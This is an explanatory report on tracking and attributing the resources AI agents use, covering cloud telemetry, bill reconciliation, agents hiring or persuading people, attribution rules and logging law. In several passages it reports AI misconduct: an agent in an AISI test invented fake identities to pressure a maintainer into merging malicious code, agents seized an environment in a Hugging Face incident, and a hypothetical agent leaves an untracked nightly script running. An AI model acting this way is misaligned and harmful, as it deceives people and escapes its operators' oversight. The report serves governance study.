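The service may be unable to determine how much computing search-1 used. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes how platforms run agents' tools in containers. Coding agents commonly get a separate container for each request, but in the paper's web-search example a single container handles calls from many requests at once. If that container uses 60 seconds of processor time while serving three requests, an equal split assigns 20 seconds to each, even if one used 50. Averages from earlier runs are a poor substitute for measurement. Zheng and colleagues found that coding agents' resource demands differed by a factor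 of 1.8 between runs of the same task.

If the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, no model provider counts the tokens. The program that runs the model can count them, but somebody at the firm has to turn that on and keep the results. Otherwise, the remaining evidence is a busy processor and a higher electricity bill, which also includes the firm's other electricity use. Watching the network doesn't help because, as Canale and Soulis point out, a model that runs on the same computer as the agent produces no external traffic.

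### What a cloud company can infer from its hardware

Because many firms that run their own models rent the hardware, Chan and colleagues suggested that cloud companies investigate unusually large uses of computing power. If a cloud company could establish that the work involved agents, it might ask the customer for proof of measures such as identifiers or logs. The proposal covers only large deployments, so a firm with three booking agents would not attract attention.

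*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) sets out what cloud companies could learn, based partly on interviews with six of them.

| Kind of record | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, network addresses | Who rents the machines |
| Billing data | Type of machine, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Measurements of a whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training a model or running one |
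| Measurements inside one machine | How busy its processors and memory are | The same, more precisely (only some companies collect this) |
| The customer's code and data | The model, the prompts, the agent's program | Which model or agent is running, but cloud companies don't normally look |

The billing data give an upper limit through simple multiplication. If the firm rents a chip that can do $10^{15}$ calculations a second and keeps it for ten hours, it can't have done more than:

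$$10^{15} \times 36{,}000 = 3.6 \times 10^{19} \text{ calculations}$$

If the chip was busy 30% of the time, the figure falls to about $1.1 \times 10^{19}$. The figure is the same whether one agent did all the work or three hundred shared it.

Power measurements can narrow down the type of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 traces of five seconds each. The chip was training or running one of 17 language models, or doing something unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated these three kinds of work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data.

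That result is impressive, but it came from a single chip running one job in a loop. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that earlier classifiers, some of which reached 95% accuracy, may do worse in real data centres, where hardware and software vary much more. It adds that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. Even a perfect classifier would put a booking agent, a translation service and a chatbot in one category, because all three run a trained model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats as an open question whether cloud companies can reliably tell from their data what a running model is being used for, such as a cyberattack.

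When a firm owns its chips, no cloud company keeps even these records. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current AI chips provide few measurements that an outsider can trust, and explores timing tests that indicate whether a chip is busy. Such tests could reveal that a supposedly idle machine was in use, but they would not connect the work to an agent.

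### A bill that doesn't match the traces

To look for untracked use, a firm can compare what it paid with what its traces explain, much as an accountant checks a bank statement against a ledger. Suppose the model provider's bill for the month is \$1,240, and the costs in the firm's traces add up to \$1,085:

$$1{,}240 - 1{,}085 = 155 \qquad\qquad \frac{155}{1{,}240} = 12.5\%$$

The missing \$155 could have many innocent causes. The firm's program may use an old price list, or the provider's billing month may end at a different hour. Some replies may have arrived without a count of hidden reasoning tokens. The program may have retried calls after a broken connection and logged only the successful attempt, or sampling may have dropped some traces. More worrying explanations include a forgotten script, a sub-agent still running after its parent stopped, and a stranger with the key.

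The total can't distinguish between these causes, but the provider's usage report might, because it breaks the calls down by time and model. Suppose the firm removes every call that matches a trace and finds this pattern in the rest:

| Unexplained | Pattern in the usage report | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| \$52 | Single calls in working hours, each a few seconds before a logged call of the same length | Repeated attempts that the program logged once |
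| \$38 | Two afternoons of calls to a model that the booking agents never use | A developer testing with the shared key |
| \$65 | \$2.50 just after two o'clock on 26 nights, starting the night after search-1's task | A scheduled job |

The firm can confirm the developer's share by asking her. For the nightly calls, it looks through the machine's scheduled jobs and finds the script. To connect the script to search-1, it needs the log entry that names the saved file. If the harness had recorded only that a tool ran successfully, the best evidence left would be the date, and another agent or an employee might also have been working that day.

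A residual of zero would not prove that all usage had been traced, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the firm's program charges stored text at the full price when the provider gives a discount, and so overstates the agents' costs by \$155. The traces now add up to \$1,240 and match the bill exactly, even though the untracked script still runs every night.

More importantly, the comparison covers only the firm's own bill:

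$$\text{residual} = \text{amount on the firm's bill} - \text{amount its traces explain}$$

If the research agent costs the employee \$60 on her own card, and search-1's questions cost the comparison service \$25, the agents have caused another \$85 of spending. Neither amount is part of the subtraction, so the residual doesn't change. The \$60 might show up in her expense claims, but only the comparison service could discover the \$25, and it has no particular reason to look.

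The same thing probably happened on a larger scale in the Hugging Face incident. Any charge for machine time in the environment the agents took over would have gone to another company's customer, so OpenAI could have fully reconciled its own accounts without finding the charge.

### Remedies inside the operator's own systems

A short-lived key for each agent instance would have stopped the nightly script. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the general approach, in which a system grants access for one task and withdraws it automatically when the task ends. The script's first call at two in the morning would have failed. If the firm wanted the price summaries, someone would have had to give the script its own key, and its costs would then have been recorded under a name.

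The firm could also make programs inherit the identifier of the agent that started them. *AgentSight* (2025) watches the operating system and uses three clues to link a program's actions to an agent:

- **Ancestry:** It records which program started which, back to the agent.
- **Timing:** It links actions that follow closely after a model's reply.
- **Matching text:** It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the model's reply in what the machine does next.

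Ancestry works well for a program that search-1 starts directly. It would probably fail for the nightly script, because the machine's scheduler starts the script and is not a descendant of search-1. Timing would fail too, since the script runs hours or weeks after the model's reply. The firm could still match the script's file name if it kept search-1's replies and compared them with much later activity. *Agent-Warden* tracks files as well as processes, so in principle a label on the script could identify the agent that wrote it.

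Agent libOS, a system for running agents that Zhang describes, takes a stricter approach. Code that an agent writes as a new tool can reach files, networks and models only through one entry point, which applies the same permission checks to it as to any other tool. The system also stores the code and its fingerprint, so the firm would have a record of anything search-1 wrote as a tool inside the system. Zhang's guarantees don't cover anything that bypasses the system and acts directly on the host machine.

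Network rules can support these measures by letting the firm's machines reach model providers only through its gateway. A forgotten script's calls must then go through the gateway, which either records them without an agent's name or refuses them. The rules don't affect a model that runs on the same machine as the script, or a laptop that an employee takes home.

A regular inventory of scheduled jobs is simpler, but it would have found this script within a month, even if the script had used a free local model. Each job needs a named owner, and somebody has to ask about the jobs that have none. *AI Trust OS* (2026) automates a similar check by comparing the sources of incoming traces with a register of approved AI systems and flagging any source not in the register. This finds unregistered systems only if they send traces, so it would miss Search-1's script, which sends none.

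All these remedies work only on accounts and computers the operator controls. The firm can't issue keys for the employee's personal account, install tracing on the comparison service's computers or list the jobs that run there.

### How much untracked use is there?

Canale and Soulis provide some of the more useful evidence, though they measured how well agents can be found, not how many there are. Their detector for Windows computers combines connections to 184 known AI services and addresses with other signs, such as installed software and programs that run commands. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI programs and 9 ordinary workloads, and ran everything five times.

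The detector found every agent in most of the runs. It also raised no false alarms on "behavioural twins", programs that act exactly like an agent but connect to a service unrelated to AI. Two simpler rules that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin. This suggests that a firm can't identify agents by behaviour alone and needs to know which service a program connects to.

The detector did worse on agents that don't run continuously. It caught an intermittent agent in about one scan in three and missed very short-lived ones. Home-made programs also leave little evidence. Claude Code, a commercial agent, left six kinds of evidence on the workstation, including configuration folders and a history of past projects. A short Python agent left two, a connection and a command window. Search-1's script runs no commands, so it would leave only the connection, for a minute or two each night. Canale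 and Soulis say their test is too small to rank detectors against each other.

Figures for whole organisations come mostly from vendors. One vendor, cited by Canale and Soulis, reports that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI footprint, but it estimated the full footprint with its own discovery product and sampled its own customers. Kurtz and Krawiecka give ratios of machine to human identities from 80:1 to 144:1, but these count every service account, access token and device, most of which have nothing to do with agents. None of these figures measures money or computing power, so a firm can't use them to judge whether an unexplained 12.5% is unusual.

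## What goes uncounted when an agent acts through people?

If twelve venue managers each spend an hour on a quotation for search-1, and an hour of a manager's time costs £25, the agent has caused £300 of work. Somebody could search the machine that a forgotten script runs on, but the managers' hours aren't recorded separately from the rest of their work that week. The managers may not even know that an agent wrote to them.

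An agent can draw on other people's money and effort in at least five ways:

| Who acts | Example | What the records usually show | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, who approves a purchase | The employee clicks "confirm" on a deposit | Her approval, the time and the payment | Which options the agent left out |
| An employee who follows advice | A colleague orders lunch for 80 because the agent estimated 80 guests | An order in his name | The advice |
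| A contractor whom the agent hires | A photographer visits the venue to check the room | The task and the payment | Unpaid time, and whether an agent or a person decided to hire |
| A stranger whom the agent persuades | A donor answers an appeal | A gift in the donor's name | What the donor would have given anyway |
| An institution that grants resources | A company gives an agent a budget | The transfer and who signed it | How far the agent's own request influenced the decision |

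Payment for hired work is usually direct use, because it comes from a card or budget that the operator assigned to the agent. The same goes for anything the agent spends from a grant. Anything else these people spend because of the agent is induced use.

The user's approval is the best documented of the five, but it can be misleading. If booking-7 shows the employee only one of the twelve venues, the log will clearly record her decision, but an investigator would need the other eleven results to see how little was left for her to decide. Advice is harder to trace because it passes between systems. The lunch order is in the purchasing software and the agent's estimate is in a chat window, and nothing connects them unless the colleague noted where he got the number.

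### People whom agents hire

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software hire people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes how an agent searches a list of people by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays when someone has done it. The platform reports that more than 776,000 people have signed up. That figure measures how many people were curious or wanted work, not how much work agents offer.

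Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. The site's server gives each poster an identifier that shows how the task arrived. People or programs had posted 204 tasks through the website, 52 with an API key and 47 through MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. The API and MCP tasks together make up 99, about a third of the total. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that these 99 tasks didn't necessarily come from autonomous agents, because a person can also use an API key. They also regard a third as a minimum for automated posting, since a program can operate a browser.

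The site's separate field for the type of poster contained "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software. A worker therefore could not reliably tell whether a person or an agent was hiring her.

Payments are easier to trace. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent can only hire people this way if its user provides card details or a login, so the charge should lead back to the user's account. Unpaid effort leaves no such trail. The 303 tasks had attracted 50,953 applications, but only 37 tasks were marked as completed. At five minutes per application, applicants would have spent about 4,200 hours applying, although people, not agents, may have posted many of the tasks. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. In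 Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter also earned nothing.

These figures describe one website about two weeks after its launch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, says researchers need to repeat the measurement on other platforms and over time before generalising from it. Semafor, citing WIRED, reports a clearer case of an agent deciding to hire. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

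A shop in San Francisco shows how employment records can hide an agent's part in a decision. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna \$100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Moneywise reports that Luna advertised two jobs and interviewed the applicants with the camera off, and that Andon Labs' staff still approve Luna's significant purchases. According to Fortune (2026), the two workers are legally employees of Andon Labs. An auditor who saw only the lease, contracts and payroll would find an ordinary shop owned by Andon Labs.

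Luna later recommended dismissing a worker, after months of warnings and extra training. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so the formal decision was theirs. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thinks a human manager would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. If he is right, the company paid some extra months of wages because the agent waited, but the payroll records would not show that connection.

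### People whom agents persuade

The best measurement of money that an AI induced strangers to spend comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They gave 2,888 people recruited online a £1 bonus, of which each could donate any part to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a short text conversation. A computer assigned people at random to one of three partners, and didn't tell them whether the partner was human:

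- **An AI fundraiser (1,528 people):** Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.
- **A professional fundraiser (1,019 people):** One of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity in earlier years.
- **A control conversation (341 people):** An AI that discussed a neutral topic.

Compared with the control conversation, the AI fundraiser increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the professionals increased it by 6.6 pence. Across 1,528 people, the AI's effect comes to about £325 in extra donations. The 95% confidence interval for its average effect is 16.6 to 26.0 pence, so the total could plausibly be anywhere between £254 and £397. Payment records would show how much each person gave, but no record could show which pounds were given because of the AI.

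People were donating money they had just received for taking part in a study, and nobody could give more than £1. The effect also may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could no longer detect an effect from either kind of fundraiser.

In the AI Village, a public project in which several agents work on their own computers while people watch, agents spent 30 days in 2025 raising money for two charities. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised \$1,481 for one and \$503 for the other. The money went to the charities, not to the agents. The agents' final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, lists 17 supporters for the first charity and 9 for the second, and links to donation pages with "claude-sonnet" in their addresses. Donors' receipts could therefore have led an investigator to the model, though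 most donations to an agent's appeal would not reveal that much.

The receipts wouldn't show why people gave. Agents with newer models repeated the fundraiser in 2026 and raised only \$510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the low total mainly to a smaller audience, because the people watching had been the main source of donations in 2025. The organisers had also closed the project's chat to humans, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. One agent wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging platform for agents, so effort wasn't the limit. Tekofsky doesn't think the two years can be compared cleanly.

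A failed attempt at persuasion can also use people's time. *Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security test in July 2026 in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public, who also suspected the code, opened it in an isolated environment.

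AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible. AISI therefore can't say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the maintainer still had to examine the code and deal with people who didn't exist. The time this took is induced use, which a count of the agent's tokens would leave out. The public record on GitHub was also misleading because it contained the invented names. AISI discovered the agent's involvement from within its own systems, after an alert about unusual traffic.

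### One fundraiser under four accounting rules

Suppose a charity's agent uses \$3 of tokens to ask supporters for donations, and they give \$2,000. They would have given \$700 without the appeal. How much of the \$2,000 should the charity count as resources the agent used?

| Rule | What it counts | Amount for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Charges to accounts assigned to the agent | \$3 |
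| Authorised spending | Spending that the agent's principal authorised | \$3 |
| Counterfactual | Donations that would not have happened without the agent | \$1,300 |
| Shapley value | The agent's average contribution to the donations | \$650 |

The agent acts on the authority of the charity, its principal. The donors spend their own money on their own authority, so the second rule excludes that spending. The first two rules agree here but can differ. If the employee in the venue case paid a £900 deposit on her own card because booking-7 recommended the venue, the second rule would count the £900 but the first would not.

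The counterfactual rule subtracts the \$700 in donations that would have happened anyway from the \$2,000 total, leaving \$1,300. Like the Shapley value, it covers only the donations, so a full account would add the \$3 of tokens.

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. With the donors treated as one party, there are only two orders:

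| Order of joining | The agent adds | The donors add |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, then donors | \$0 | \$2,000 |
| Donors, then agent | \$1,300 | \$700 |
| Average | \$650 | \$1,350 |

An agent with no donors raises nothing, so it adds \$0 when it joins first. When it joins second, it adds \$1,300, increasing the donations from \$700 to \$2,000. The two averages add up to the \$2,000 that the donors gave.

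### Can anyone measure the \$700?

Providers' meters measure direct use, and approval records show authorised spending. The other two rules depend on the \$700, which nobody can observe once the agent has sent the appeal.

The charity could estimate the agent's effect with a control group. Suppose it randomly splits 20,000 supporters in half and sends the appeal to only one half. If the half that received it gives \$2,000 and the other half gives \$700, the best estimate of the agent's effect is \$1,300. The estimate applies only to the group. A control group can't show whether a particular supporter who received the appeal and gave \$50 would have given \$50 or nothing without it. The charity would also have to decide how long to keep counting donations, since someone who gives in June because of the appeal may skip her usual gift in December.

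Most campaigns, including the one in the AI Village, have no control group. The AI Village campaign also had at most 26 supporters in 2025, so one or two large gifts could have changed any estimate of its effect. An operator that expected to be charged for induced use would also have a reason to argue that donors would have given generously without its agent.

### Double counting and fairness

The counterfactual rule, which attributes to each party whatever would not have happened without it, can count the same money twice. Donations would have been \$1,300 lower without the agent and \$2,000 lower without the donors. The rule therefore attributes a total of \$3,300 to the agent and the donors, although the gifts came to \$2,000.

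The rule can also attribute too little to an agent. Suppose two agents send similar appeals to the same supporters, and either appeal alone would have raised the full \$2,000. Removing either agent would change nothing, so the rule attributes \$0 to each, even though together they raised an extra \$1,300. The Hugging Face attack posed the same problem, because other agents soon reproduced the first agent's way in. The Shapley value would divide the \$2,000 into about \$217 for each agent and \$1,567 for the donors.

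The Shapley value avoids both errors, but the result depends on who counts as a party. Suppose one sub-agent writes the charity's appeal, another sends it, and neither can raise anything alone. The extra \$1,300 now has three necessary parties, the two sub-agents and the donors, and the Shapley value gives each a third:

$$\frac{1{,}300}{3} \approx 433$$

The sub-agents together receive about \$867, but a single agent that did the same work would receive \$650, so somebody would have to decide what counts as one agent before doing the calculation. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of parties, because it requires the amount that every possible combination of them would have raised. Ten parties have 1,024 combinations, most of which nobody will ever try.

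None of the four rules depends on how the agent raised the money, so an honest appeal and a fraudulent one that raise the same sums get the same figures. Donors may not notice the difference. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, the share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people felt that their partner had lied.

The donors also wanted to give, and may be glad that somebody asked. Counting the \$1,300 as a cost that the agent imposed on them would be unfair to an honest charity, but if an agent had deceived the donors, counting it as \$0 would be just as unfair to them.

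### Two precedents: futures trading and carbon emissions

Regulators of futures markets have long had to decide whose holdings count towards a limit. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how large a speculative position one person may hold in certain agricultural commodities. A trader could evade the limit by spreading her contracts over ten accounts, so the CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) explains which accounts she must add together. With some exceptions, they are:

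- accounts whose trading she controls,
- accounts in which she owns 10% or more, and
- the positions of anyone with whom she is acting under an express or implied agreement.

The list doesn't include people she has only persuaded. If her newsletter convinces a thousand readers to buy wheat, their contracts don't count toward her total unless the readers have an agreement with her. Applied to the charity's agent, the same test would leave out the donors and give a total of \$3. It would probably include a contractor who followed the agent's instructions.

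The test suits groups of agents better. The agents that shared their work on a message board during the Hugging Face attack had separate tasks and budgets, but they were arguably acting under an agreement. A rule like the CFTC's would add up their resource use and compare the total with one limit.

In a 2013 proposal, the CFTC argued that owning more than half of another company raised the risk of direct or indirect influence over that company's trading. It was still using ownership as a substitute for influence. Company records show who owns a company, but not who influences its trading.

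One of the exceptions would work badly for agents. Certain investment funds don't have to count positions managed by an "independent account controller", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) defines as someone who makes trading decisions without the fund's day-to-day direction. If a regulator copied that exception for agents, an operator that left its agent unsupervised would have less to count than one that supervised it closely.

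Carbon accounting takes nearly the opposite approach. A company reports direct emissions from sources it owns or controls ("scope 1"), emissions from the energy it buys ("scope 2"), and other indirect emissions from its suppliers, customers and employees' travel ("scope 3"). When an employee flies to a conference, the airline reports the flight's emissions as direct, and the employee's company reports its share of them as indirect. Persefoni, which sells carbon-accounting software, says this double counting is deliberate.

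Counting the same emissions in several companies' accounts does little harm as long as nobody adds the totals together, and it shows each company where it might reduce emissions. These accounts also record actual emissions, so the firm doesn't have to estimate whether the plane would have flown without its employee. A charity could report its agent's appeal the same way, listing \$3 of direct use and \$2,000 of related donations. The \$2,000 overstates the agent's effect, but the charity can read it from its own bank statement.

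### Would counting induced use penalise helpful agents?

Nearly every useful agent causes people to spend something. A repair assistant that correctly tells a shopkeeper to replace the roof may lead the shopkeeper to spend \$20,000. If that spending counted against the assistant's budget, the assistant would have to stop after one good answer, and its operator would learn to build assistants that avoid giving advice. Agents that save money create a different problem. If search-1 finds a venue that costs £400 less, its counterfactual figure is minus £400, and an operator could try to use the saving to offset harm done elsewhere.

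Induced use could instead trigger a report. For example, once an agent had raised \$1,000 from people outside the organisation that runs it, the operator would have to report who the agent approached, whether they knew it was an AI, and where the money went. The agent could continue while the operator prepared the report. A roof repair might not need a report if the shopkeeper was the assistant's own user.

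Futures exchanges similarly set lower-stakes thresholds, called accountability levels, in addition to fixed limits. If a trader's position exceeds an accountability level, the exchange may ask the trader to explain it. CME Group's *Position Limits* applies the same tests of control and ownership to both fixed limits and accountability levels. Traders who claim an exemption from the CFTC's aggregation rule must also give the CFTC information on request.

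A reporting threshold could use the full \$2,000 and avoid the argument over the \$700. It would be crude and produce many reports about harmless fundraisers. It would also miss induced use that nobody records, such as the venue managers' twelve hours. For money and paid work, though, a threshold seems to suit an uncertain estimate better than a cap does, because a wrong estimate would lead to an unnecessary report instead of stopping a useful agent.

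### What a resource cap limits

An agent can stay within a budget like those Ye and Tan or Khan describe while its effects grow far beyond it. The charity's agent stayed within a \$3 cap and induced \$1,300 of donations, or about \$433 for each dollar of tokens. A second appeal to the same supporters would probably have a lower ratio, but the cap doesn't limit the ratio, so it can't set an upper limit on the agent's impact by itself.

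A spending cap limits how much an agent can attempt. At five cents a conversation, a \$3 budget pays for 60 conversations. At \$25 a task, the median price Mehta and Deshkumar found for hired help, \$1,000 pays for 40 tasks. A cap therefore offers some protection against an agent that needs to reach thousands of people, but only weak protection against one that needs a single official to approve a grant.

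Smaller budgets may also make an agent less persuasive, though perhaps not by much. In one experiment on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly the message length and writing speed of human debaters. Its messages averaged 55 words, down from 294, over nearly the same number of turns. Its effect on people's opinions fell by 4.2 percentage points, from roughly 14, leaving about 70% of the effect. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed, and they didn't repeat the test with donations.

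Gifts to the agent itself would be a more serious problem. If the supporters had paid the \$2,000 into a wallet that the agent could spend from, the agent could have bought more than 600 further rounds of appeals at \$3 each. To prevent this, the operator would have to cap the agent's total spending, wherever the money came from. The possibility of such gifts also weakens Arbel and colleagues' argument that the law can influence agents by taking away their resources, because generous supporters might soon replace what a court had confiscated.

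An operator can also limit what can be counted before anyone responds, such as how many strangers an agent contacts, how many people it hires and how much money it asks for. With a limit of three venues, search-1 would have taken up three hours of managers' time instead of twelve. The agent in AISI's test would have been harder to stop this way, because it needed only one maintainer to approve its code.

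## Who can require identifiers and logs, and who may read them?

The firm in the venue case labels its agents' requests and logs their steps voluntarily. An operator with something to hide wouldn't, so these measures won't spread beyond careful companies unless someone can require them. The parties that could require them each control something an agent needs.

| Party | What it can demand | Agents it can't reach |
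|---|---|---|
| Websites and banks | An identifier before they accept a request or a payment | Agents that pass for people, and agents that go to a less strict service |
| Model providers | Labels and logs, as a condition of using the model | Agents that run on downloaded models |
| Cloud companies | Proof that a large customer has identifiers or logs in place | Small deployments, and agents on their owners' machines |
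| Governments | Legal duties on any of the others, and on operators | Agents whose operators are abroad or hidden |

Websites and banks can impose requirements on the widest range of agents. Someone who runs a downloaded model on her own laptop needs no model provider or cloud company, but her agent still needs a bank to move money. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, suggests that banks could accept only agents with identifiers from companies they trust. An agent can get around such a rule by clicking through a website as a person would. The service could use tests that only people pass, or ask for proof of a human's identity before risky actions, but an agent might forge or steal the documents. Chan and colleagues expect many operators to use the interface built for software anyway, because it is more convenient. A rule that applies only to that interface would therefore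 mostly cover agents whose operators aren't trying to avoid identification.

Websites also have commercial reasons to identify which visitors are agents. Flanagan points out that an agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest item without seeing an advertisement challenges some existing business models. Amazon earns money from advertisements that such an agent would skip, and it blocked Meta's shopping agent partly because the agent did not identify itself. A shop could use the same identifier to trace fraud and to block agents that reduce its sales.

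Model providers can require identifiers and logs even for an agent that passes for a person, because they process the text that produces each of its clicks. But a provider that insists on keeping logs may lose customers to one that doesn't. Governments could prevent this by imposing the same requirement on all providers. However, fines deter only operators that the authorities can find, and identifiers are meant to make finding them possible in the first place.

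### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains specific logging duties, but they don't apply yet. They cover only high-risk systems, which don't include a venue-booking agent. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and certain systems in products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I, such as lifts.

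The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text of the main rule, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people recognise risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

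Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require an identifier for each agent instance. A company whose hiring agent starts five sub-agents could keep one log that doesn't separate them, and argue that this gives the "appropriate" traceability the article asks for. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't meet the requirement when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to check it. The question is open, since no court can have applied the article to a hiring agent yet.

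The text of the Act's Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A "provider" is the company that puts the finished system on the market, which need not be the model provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for "deployers", the organisations that use the system. If a company's agent rejected a job applicant in January 2028 and she complained in September, the company might already have lawfully deleted the log.

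Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, as *Article 26* confirms for deployers. A model provider's copy of each call usually isn't under the deployer's control, so the Act may not protect the record that best shows what the agent had read. The duties also don't cover personal, non-professional use, which is excluded by the definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

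The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the logging rules for years. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change, but the amended article doesn't cover this.

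Article 50(2) of the Act already requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A venue's software might now detect that an AI wrote search-1's enquiry, but the mark doesn't have to show whose AI it was.

The 2026 regulation also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI companies directly, order those companies to give access to their systems and to keep any data it needs to check compliance. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that resists an investigation. It may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the authorities that supervise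 the market. None of these provisions gives a person harmed by an agent a copy of the records, and an order to keep data doesn't help if nobody logged the agent's actions.

China and Estonia have started with identity instead. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, citing the South China Morning Post, describes China's first national standard on connecting AI agents. The standard has seven parts and provides for a unified identity management system for all agents. Estonia plans to assign digital identities to agents. Neither description specifies whether an "agent" is a product that runs for years or a copy that runs for ten minutes. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has a voluntary initiative on agents, which can influence companies but can't compel them.

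| Measure | Status | Identifier for each instance? | Log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | In force | No, only a mark that AI made the content | No |
| China's standard on agent interconnection | National standard, announced in 2026 | An identity for each agent, but of an unclear kind | None reported |
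| Estonia's agent identities | Plan | An identity for each agent, but of an unclear kind | None reported |
| NIST's initiative | Voluntary | Not required | Not required |

None of these measures clearly requires the label that would have distinguished payment-2 from booking-7.

### An agent's log as a record of its user's life

Suppose the employee also uses an agent at home. It books her medical appointments, compares mortgages, answers her sister's emails and looks for a new job. Each service sees only its own part of this activity, while the agent's log contains all of it, along with her instructions.

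An agent's log reveals more than a browsing history because it contains the user's instructions. Flanagan compares the two kinds of record for a person looking for a flight. The browsing history shows that she visited several airline websites. The agent's log shows that she asked for a flight that suits a particular medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The log includes her aims, her limits and the decisions she was willing to hand over, which is more than an airline needs to know to sell her a ticket.

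Even without a detailed log, a shared identifier would let a clinic, a bank and a recruiter match their records. Browser makers and regulators have spent years trying to limit this kind of tracking between websites, and a permanent agent identifier could bring it back.

Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because a hosted agent's activities all pass through one company, while a person's are scattered among her phone, car and conversations. A government could demand that company's records, or the company could misuse them. Cloud companies raise the same worry on a larger scale, because a handful of them dominate the market and monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Poor security at any of these companies could let a thief steal the records. The logs also contain information about people who never chose to use an agent, such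 as the sister who wrote the emails.

Businesses already act on these concerns. Model providers offer them services that store no inputs or outputs, the right to delete logs after a set time, and promises not to train models on their data. Businesses want these terms more to protect trade secrets than private life, but either way an investigator may find no logs. A private user on an ordinary subscription may not be offered the same terms. A rule that let businesses keep them but required logs for everyone else would therefore leave out the people who most need the protection.

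Keeping less detail in logs protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to trace. In Zhu and Pu's tests, the models that read the logs couldn't find the faulty step once the content of the decision was missing. Investigators often need the part of the log that the user would most like to keep private. Collecting more where the risk is greater, as Chan and colleagues propose, seems right for an agent that trades shares or orders chemicals, but it leaves some ordinary mistakes unexplained, perhaps including the second deposit.

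### Pseudonyms and limits on access

One remedy is to give the venue an identifier that doesn't name anybody, while a trusted intermediary keeps the employee's name until a court or another authority orders its release. The venue can still block or report the agent, and usually nobody learns who she is.

A pseudonym protects an employee less if she uses it everywhere. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* describes x402, a payment protocol in which a digital wallet's signature shows which user authorised an agent. The signature identifies a wallet rather than a legal name, so it works as a pseudonym. But the protocol uses proofs recorded on a blockchain. If that record is public, anyone who connects the wallet to the employee can look up the wallet's other payments.

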